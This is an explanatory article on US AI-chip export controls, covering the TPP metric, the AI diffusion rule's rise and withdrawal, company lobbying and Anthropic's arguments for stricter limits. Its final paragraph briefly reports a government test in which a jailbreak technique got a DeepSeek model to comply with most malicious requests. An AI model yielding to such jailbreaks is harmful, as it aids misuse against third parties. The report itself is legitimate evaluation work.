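# AI Developer and Chipmaker Lobbying over Semiconductor Export Controls

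## What do US chip export controls restrict, and how do companies influence them?

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed the government's permission to send them to China. Later rules extended this requirement to dozens of other countries, and the limits on what China may buy have changed more than once. The companies with the most at stake have lobbied over these rules throughout. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has campaigned against the restrictions, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked for stricter ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the large cloud companies have sought easier access to the chips for allied countries and the Gulf states.

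### The chips and the companies that need them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly, which takes more arithmetic than any single chip could finish in a useful time. Developers therefore buy tens of thousands of chips that each perform thousands of operations at once, and connect them in a data center to split the work. In June 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s in its Colossus computing fleet, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank IFP that warned against large sales to China. Running a finished model for users, which the industry calls inference, also takes many chips.

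Developers can split work across many chips, so a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more. IFP estimated that Chinese labs using older-generation H200s could match American training clusters for about 50% more money. A limit on each chip's performance therefore works partly by raising the buyer's costs, and the number of chips sold matters as well as their quality.

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips but own no chip factories, so TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures for both. In late 2025 IFP put Nvidia's share of American AI chip production at 63% and that of Google, which designs its own chips, at roughly 13%. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing, buy chips in bulk. The main American ones are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing they use. An export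 rule affects these businesses differently. Nvidia loses a customer and a hyperscaler may lose a place to build data centers, while a developer that sells no chips may see a foreign competitor struggle to get enough of them.

### Licenses, lists and letters

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules and handles license applications. The foreign direct product rule extends its authority to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, including chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. An applicant for an AI chip license must attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total computing power, according to the copy of the regulations posted in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a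 trade reference site. BIS generally approves no more chips than the order covers.

The strictness of an export control depends on both whether a chip needs a license and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges license applications. BIS may apply a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or a case-by-case review. A company can gain a great deal from a change in that policy even if the list of controlled chips stays the same. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

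The controls also depend on the destination, which BIS sorts into country groups. The strictest chip controls apply to Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrated the 2023 rules with the example of an H100 shipped to Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably approve the license if the buyer were a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud, but would probably refuse it if the buyer were a subsidiary of China's Alibaba.

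In this example, as in much of the later lobbying, where a buyer is headquartered matters as well as where it is located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a license too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. BIS had by then stopped enforcing a newer rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted all countries into three tiers. In November 2026 BIS added license requirements for five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a forbidden buyer, place or use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes an exclusion for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States.

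BIS can also restrict sales to particular companies. Its Entity List names foreign firms and people whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to supply them. The Chinese technology company Huawei is the best-known entry. For a long time, the license requirement applied only to the companies and subsidiaries named on the list, so a listed company could sell a business to an unlisted buyer and free that business from the requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a consortium tied to the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed business with American suppliers.

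The fastest way for BIS to restrict a product is to inform a company by letter that the product now needs a license for a given destination. The letter takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it had received one in August 2022, covering its A100 and H100 chips, about six weeks before the first general rule. In 2025 BIS informed the makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because BIS can lift these restrictions the same way it imposes them, companies have a strong reason to seek private meetings with the officials who decide.

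### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip falls under the controls depends above all on its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the maker's stated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Chips often run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length makes results for different formats roughly comparable. If the results differ, the highest one counts. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the best-known threshold, with 300 trillion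 operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit speed that IFP uses gives the same result, since 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. NVIDIA's product page lists speeds twice as high, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8, but those figures are for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The regulation counts only dense arithmetic, which includes every multiplication. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

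Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, is far slower than the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That is less than half the 4,800 threshold and about 15% of the H100's score.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on October 7, 2022, covered chips bound for China and Macau that were both fast, with a score of 4,800 or more, and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. It also restricted the machinery for making advanced semiconductors. Nvidia kept its processors but slowed the links between them to 400 gigabytes per second, creating the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language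 model. BIS believed that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET quotes it. In October 2023, it dropped the link speed criterion, extended the controls to 43 more countries and added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimeters. Density is a rough gauge of how advanced a chip is, and it let BIS restrict weaker data center chips without also restricting old ones.

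For chips that makers design or market for data centers, the 2023 thresholds were these:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full license |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full license |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | lighter procedure |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | lighter procedure |

Under the lighter procedure, an exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to an arms-embargoed country and needs no license for other destinations. Gaming cards are subject only to this procedure, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or higher.

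The H20 falls in the gap between the rows because its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its performance density is under 3.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts that density at 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. Nvidia reached both numbers by disabling many of the cores on the H100's silicon, which lowers the chip's speed without changing its area. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" with the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2.

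Patel and colleagues also pointed out that TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory. Bandwidth matters for inference because the chip spends much of that time waiting for data. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and they put the H20 more than 20% ahead at running language models. TPP is a fair guide to a chip's value for training but a poor one for inference, so both sides of the later argument over the H20 could cite accurate figures.

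### How companies reach the people who decide

BIS has issued its main chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. Companies then submit comments to try to influence the next version. The 2022 rule drew 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. Some commenters wanted more consultation before BIS acted, and others wanted simpler rules or more time to comply. BIS refused a long delay because, it said, six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, but it simplified the calculation for chips. Commenters may file a confidential version alongside a public one, so the public record can omit the sales figures a company relies on in its argument.

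Companies also influence the rules less visibly, through technical advisory committees, which are standing panels of industry specialists that advise the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with these committees to revise the parameters for controlled chips, so industry helped shape the thresholds that decide which products it may sell. The 2023 version of the rule was still stricter, restricting more chips in more countries. Industry's influence is easier to see in the rule's definitions and procedures than in its overall direction.

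Companies can again comment, until January 19, 2027, on an interim final rule, issued in November 2026, that covers remote access to chips over a network. The rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing, about 760 H100s' worth, to companies with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster singled out that threshold as a subject for industry comments and suggested that clients consider raising concerns with the agency directly or through trade associations.

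Trade associations let a company lobby without using its own name. The Semiconductor Industry Association, for example, represents chip companies as a group. But members have to agree on a position, and chip designers and their customers sometimes want different policies.

Companies also have reason to lobby offices other than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). It is unusual for an agency to credit other offices with its own regulation. A meeting at the White House or the Treasury may therefore help a company more than one at the Commerce Department.

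Companies also seek influence through Congress. Executives testify at hearings, and lawmakers pass companies' complaints on to the agencies. One member of Congress told BIS that a constituent considered the 2022 rule too broad and expected foreign products, some of them Chinese, to fill the gap. Companies try to add provisions to bills or keep them out, and much of that effort goes into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The NDAA nearly always passes, so an amendment that could never become law alone has a real chance there, and its opponents must get it removed before the text is final.

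The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes some of this activity public. Companies that employ lobbyists, and the outside firms they hire, must register and file a report every quarter. A company's report gives its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. It does not give the position the company took, the officials it met or the amount it spent on any one issue. Nvidia could lobby against a chip bill and Anthropic for it, and their entries might look identical.

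The disclosure law also leaves out much of what influences export policy. Testimony, formal comments on a rule, advisory committee work and conversations with most career officials do not count as lobbying contacts. A chief executive who sees the president a few times a year need not register, because the law defines a lobbyist as someone who spends at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Companies can total their spending using either the disclosure law's definition of lobbying or the tax code's, so two companies' totals are not strictly comparable.

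## What was the AI diffusion rule, and why was it withdrawn?

A week before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended its chip controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, required an export license for advanced AI chips going to any country, but waived or relaxed that requirement for most buyers. The rule took effect on January 13, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

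### How many chips each country could buy

Companies and reporters described the rule as having three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company needed no license if both its headquarters and its data center were in Tier 1, so an Indian company's data center in Germany did not qualify. Exempt companies had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a very large model. Tier 3 was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where BIS kept its presumption of denial for license applications.

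Tier 2 covered all other countries, and most of the new restrictions applied to them. It included Poland, Greece, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The simplest way for a Tier 2 buyer to get chips was an exception for small purchases. Each buyer could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Larger purchases needed a license, which BIS would presume to approve until the licensed chips in that country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, in total from 2025 through 2027. BIS would refuse licenses beyond that cap. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could get its country's cap raised, at most to double. Every Tier 2 country started with the same cap, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *The Parting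 Blow* put it. That cap was about a third of the H100s xAI alone had by June 2025.

Data center companies could avoid the country cap if BIS approved them as trusted operators. One of the two kinds of approval, "national validated end user" status, gave a company its own allowance in each country where it was approved, and the allowance grew every quarter. BIS set these allowances to keep such companies about 12 months behind the largest clusters it expected leading developers to need.

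| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One Tier 2 country, licensed chips, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
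| One national operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Only companies headquartered in Tier 1, such as the American hyperscalers, could become "universal validated end users." A single approval let such a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but it could put no more than 25% of its total computing power in Tier 2 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

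An approved American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with up to 70,000 in Poland, which is more than Poland's entire cap for licensed chips. This was possible because approved operators' chips did not count toward a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The much-quoted figure of 50,000 chips therefore mattered most to local buyers and to companies without approval. For approved hyperscalers, the percentage limits and security conditions mattered more. The conditions included FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

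The rule also created a control on model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. The control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would presumptively deny licenses to send these weights to a Tier 2 company, but a Tier 1 company could store its own weights in a Tier 2 country if it met security conditions. The rule placed no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet.

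An H100 can theoretically perform up to 989.5 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster of 1,700 would need almost two years to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 50,000 would need about 23 days. Real training runs are much slower, but a country could still have trained a model of that size within its cap if it had put all its chips in one place. BIS wrote that it wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier, which it expected to have advanced by then.

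### Why the government wanted a worldwide rule

Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of a list of hostile or risky countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security now wanted to control large quantities everywhere, partly because of diversion, citing press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. If every large shipment needed permission, officials would at least know where the chips were and who was using them.

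BIS was also concerned about the models themselves, because it expected the next generation to make it much easier for people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A thief could copy a model's weights and send them anywhere instantly, so BIS considered every foreign site that held them a risk, even in an allied country. Keeping the largest clusters in a few trusted places for a time would let the government learn what each generation of models could do before those models spread.

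BIS acknowledged that the caps had drawbacks, since American developers might need large clusters abroad to compete and foreign users would find applications that American firms would miss. The caps were therefore partly a bargaining tool. Governments could raise theirs by giving assurances, and operators could avoid them by accepting security requirements. In late January, the law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials".

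### What the companies objected to

The software and cloud company Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck criticized a draft of more than two hundred pages. He argued that country quotas would work only if buyers had no other supplier. Customers could make up for weaker Chinese chips by installing more of them, he argued, and Beijing could subsidize the price. He compared the situation to telecommunications, where Huawei had won much of the world market with cheap equipment.

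The rest of the industry made a similar argument. The Semiconductor Industry Association, in a statement that the trade services firm TecEx reproduced, warned against "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the rule a gift to China's AI sector in a post titled *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He reported that customers in Tier 2 countries already worried about whether they could buy enough computing in future years. By his account, the rule could do damage well before any country reached its cap, because a customer planning a data center wants to know that it can expand.

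The strength of this argument depends on how many chips Chinese companies could have exported, and neither side gave a number. BIS replied in general terms that a narrow focus on the frontier would leave most commerce "largely unimpeded". Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, but did not explain how he reached that figure. A month later, he conceded that China's alternatives might be inferior for now, but expected foreign demand to finance their improvement.

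Nvidia put more emphasis on overreach. In the company's January 13 statement, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs" and would do nothing for security. The first claim is misleading. Some gaming cards are powerful enough to meet the technical definition of a controlled chip, but an existing license exception already covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers. BIS extended that exception from country groups D:1 and D:4 to the rest of the world, so exporters could ship gaming cards without a license to any destination except Macau and countries in the arms-embargoed group. Nvidia was more accurate in writing that the rule would affect sales worldwide, which was the rule's purpose.

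Oracle's most specific complaints concerned the limits on approved operators. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) divided the 25% total limit by the 7% per-country limit to get 3.57, and concluded that the rule in effect shrank 143 Tier 2 countries to three and a half. That is true only if a company places the full 7% in each country it enters, and it could instead put 1% in each of 25 countries. The limits would have been a real obstacle to building a few very large foreign sites, but much less of one to building many small ones.

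His objection to measuring by percentage was stronger. He argued that the rule let a company export more chips to a country whenever it installed more at home, even for gaming or office software, although this did not change how dangerous the exported chips were. The percentages also favored companies that already had the most computing. A company with 100,000 H100s could place 7,000 in one Tier 2 country, while a company with a million could place 70,000 under identical security conditions. The percentages are hard to defend as a way to prevent diversion, but they make more sense as a way to keep most of the world's largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, which was also one of BIS's aims.

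The cloud companies disagreed about security requirements. Glueck wrote that no data center abroad complied with FedRAMP High, which requires a location under US jurisdiction, and that applying the standard to ordinary commercial data would transform the economics of the business. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and the restrictions on use, and to give the Commerce Department more resources to enforce them. But it asked the administration to abolish the numerical caps and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. Smith argued for the standards on security grounds, though a company confident of meeting them would also have less to fear from them than its competitors would.

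Finkle and Glueck both complained about how the administration had made the rule. Finkle called it "drafted in secret", which is an exaggeration because Oracle was criticizing the draft in detail almost a month earlier. BIS had also worked with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. But it issued the rule without first publishing a proposal for comment, which Glueck thought it should have done. He asked the new administration to withdraw the rule and start again with a formal proposal. He also said that American industry did not oppose stricter controls aimed at China.

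### How the rule came to be dropped

The lobbying failed at first. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had pressed the Biden administration to abandon the plan, according to New York Times reporting that Fortune (2025) summarized. Glueck's posts indicate some of what changed between the draft and the published rule. The time to comply doubled from 60 days to 120, which companies would have welcomed, but the list of favored allies shrank from 20 to 18, losing Poland and Switzerland.

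The companies then turned to the incoming administration. In his statement, Finkle praised Trump's first term and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) noted that Nvidia had long preferred to leave such arguments to trade associations. In his post, Smith quoted Vice President Vance approvingly and tied the issue to the trade deficit, citing generators that workers in Indiana made for data centers in Poland.

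By May 6, Microsoft and Nvidia had spent months trying to persuade the administration to overhaul the policy, according to Combs's article *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* in the Emirati newspaper The National. Anthropic stood out by supporting most of the rule, though it wanted a way for Tier 2 countries with secure data centers to obtain more chips.

A week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Its main reasons were that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

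Both reasons match what the companies had been arguing, and the second is close to Microsoft's wording. This suggests that lobbying caused the withdrawal, but the evidence is circumstantial. Foreign governments had the same complaint and could make it themselves. An official from one Tier 2 country told Combs that the country was among the largest hubs for data centers, and that the White House "had no idea about that" when it announced the rule. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster attributed the protests that preceded the withdrawal to both industry and US partners and allies.

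The administration also had its own reasons for withdrawing the rule. In his statement, Kessler rejected it as a Biden policy, and worldwide caps would have limited what Trump could offer other governments. Goldman had suggested in January that Trump might like to use chip licenses to bargain with second-tier countries. In early May, shortly before Trump was due to visit the UAE, officials were considering a deal to exempt the country from most of the restrictions, according to a source who spoke to Combs.

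BIS announced the withdrawal before the public comment period closed on May 15, so formal comments can have had almost no influence on the decision. If the companies changed the outcome, they did it mainly through public statements and direct contact with officials. The administration did not follow any one company's plan. Microsoft had asked it to keep the security standards, and Oracle had asked for a formal proposal with industry consultation, but the administration stopped enforcing the whole framework and promised to replace it later. The companies had made nearly the same case to Biden's officials and lost, which suggests that the change of government mattered more than the quality of the lobbying. Lobbying may still have affected how soon the new officials acted and what reasons they gave.

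### The guidance and the legal uncertainty that followed

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Reed Smith explains that one, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, warned exporters that they could need a license, or face penalties, if they knew their chips would be used for certain kinds of AI training. Another document advised companies on how to detect and prevent diversion.

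The remaining document concerned Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. BIS suspected that manufacturers had made them in violation of US controls, so companies using them might also be breaking the law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that penalties could include imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. BIS's position at first seemed absolute. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate the controls, but three days later BIS published a revised press release that refers only to "the risks" of using such chips.

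None of these documents replaced the worldwide licensing system. They relied largely on what exporters knew or should have noticed about their customers, while the diffusion rule would have required exporters to get the government's permission before making large shipments.

The rule also remained in the regulations. It had been in effect since January 13, and a press release does not repeal a regulation. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission, but its official agenda for spring 2025 listed rescinding only "portions" of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation. A draft final rule did not reach the White House budget office until February 2026. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on selling the H200 to China that January, it amended a paragraph that came from the diffusion rule. The copy of the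 regulations that CustomsMobile posted in August 2026 still contained instructions for applicants whose destination had a per-country allocation.

This left exporters unsure not only about the caps but also about whether they still needed a license to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), and exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS took more than a year to confirm that it had not, closing what Crowell & Moring (2026) called "an ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback". Any exporter that had taken the May 2025 announcement to end the requirement, and had since supplied a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia without a license, had broken the law.

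Pillsbury observes that companies had to decide for themselves how much of the unenforced rule to follow. A promise not to enforce a rule protects companies less than repeal does, because officials can withdraw the promise without changing any regulation. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to determine whether the press release was a "rule". If so, the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress. BIS removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations on November 19, 2026.

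## Why does Anthropic ask for stricter chip controls?

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the diffusion rule and tighten parts of it. It argues that computing power largely determines how capable an AI system is, that very capable systems will arrive within a few years and will matter militarily, and that China cannot yet make enough good chips to build them. It concludes that the United States can keep a lead by withholding American chips, and can use that lead to make AI safer and to protect itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, made most of this argument in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

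### Computing power and capability

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each gain takes ten times the spending, so a developer with far fewer chips falls behind.

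In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models, and it had reported a training cost of only about $6 million for the underlying model, V3. This seemed to undermine the case for chip controls, because restricting chips achieves little if good engineering can replace them. Amodei replied that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold each year, and he judged that V3 trailed the leading American models by a gap equivalent to another twofold difference in cost. A model like V3 should then cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, and he put the cost of Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. He argued that developers spend such savings on training better models, so efficiency does not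 reduce the demand for chips. The fourfold and twofold figures are his own estimates, but moderate errors in either would not change the conclusion.

Amodei added that DeepSeek was a poor test of the controls because it had plenty of chips, reportedly about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation (H100s, H800s and H20s), and was not much more constrained than American companies. Three months later, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described chips as DeepSeek's main constraint. It quoted the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power for the same results, and attributed to him an estimate of up to four times as much when their less efficient use of data was included. The two accounts are consistent only if the shortage mattered more for DeepSeek's next models than for those it had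 already trained. Amodei did expect the gap with American companies to grow with the next generation of data centers.

Anthropic also cited figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that, since late 2021, American labs had increased the computing power they used for training fivefold a year and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the gap grows almost fivefold in three years. But the Chinese slowdown began nearly a year before the first chip controls, in October 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of it.

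Anthropic's fullest recent statement, the policy paper *2028* (May 2026), answers the objection that a shortage of chips might push Chinese researchers to find better methods. *2028* argues that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, so the company with more computing power should also find more improvements. This advantage would grow as AI systems took over more of the research. By December 2026, the prospect of AI improving itself was central to the debate over American technology controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

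Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead, a small lead given the much larger American advantage in chips. It attributed the small gap to smuggling, the use of data centers abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If this explanation is right, chip controls alone would not secure the lead, because a Chinese lab that can copy results from American models needs fewer chips of its own. Anthropic argues that such a lab would still need a substantial number.

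### Military value and timing

Anthropic (2025) told the White House in March 2025 that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on a problem for days or weeks, and operate computers and laboratory equipment. Amodei expected such systems to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

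Chip controls delay China, so their value depends on when powerful AI arrives. A three-year delay could be decisive if powerful AI arrives within three years, but it is worth much less if powerful AI takes fifteen, because China would have time to build a chip industry.

Anthropic's military argument in *2028* relies partly on the Chinese military's existing purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company's most concrete example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure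 before anyone had fixed the bugs. Anthropic also fears that AI could replace the human enforcers authoritarian governments now depend on.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but called the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and logistics also decide wars.

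Amodei had used some of the same facts to argue for controls. He wrote in 2025 that if both countries had equally good AI, China's industrial base and its ability to direct talent and money to the military could put it ahead. The United States would need better AI to compensate. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic conceded that China could also gain the advantage with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster. These arguments explain why Anthropic wants a lead, but they don't answer Bauschard's question of how large a lead would be enough. The argument for a lead is strongest for cyberattacks, because a country could do great damage with even a few months of sole access to a tool.

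### China's chip industry

Anthropic compared the computing per watt of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips to show how far behind Chinese chips were. The last column below adds each chip's total processing performance, calculated from the same speeds.

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Watts | Operations per watt (trillion per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 5,120 |
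| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 4,992 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 12,480 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 40,000 |

Huawei improved its chips' computing per watt by 14% in five years, while Nvidia improved its own by 167% in four. But the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's 910C is almost 80% of that of Nvidia's H100. China also has cheap and abundant energy, as Anthropic noted in 2026, so a less efficient chip is a smaller handicap there than in a country short of electricity.

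Anthropic's better argument is about how many chips China can make. In its 2025 comments, the company reported that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips came out of the factory without defects. Chinese factories also lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Feith (2026) also told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind, partly because of the controls.

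In response to the common objection that controls will make China build its own chip industry faster, Anthropic said that Beijing had launched its main chip programs years before the controls. It also cited an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed concerns that importing American chips would slow China's self-sufficiency. This shows that Beijing wanted its own industry anyway, but the controls may still have sped it up, since a Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve.

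In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argued that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and called for sustained investment in American innovation alongside narrower restrictions. Amodei could agree that controls delay China, and he differs from Wessner mostly on whether a delay is enough. He has argued that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years.

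### What the lead is for

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead militarily. If it could not, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that people in China should still benefit from AI in medicine and science.

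Unlike that essay and the April 2025 comments, *2028* presented the lead as time for safety work. Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also doubted Chinese labs' safety practices, noting that only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test of a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

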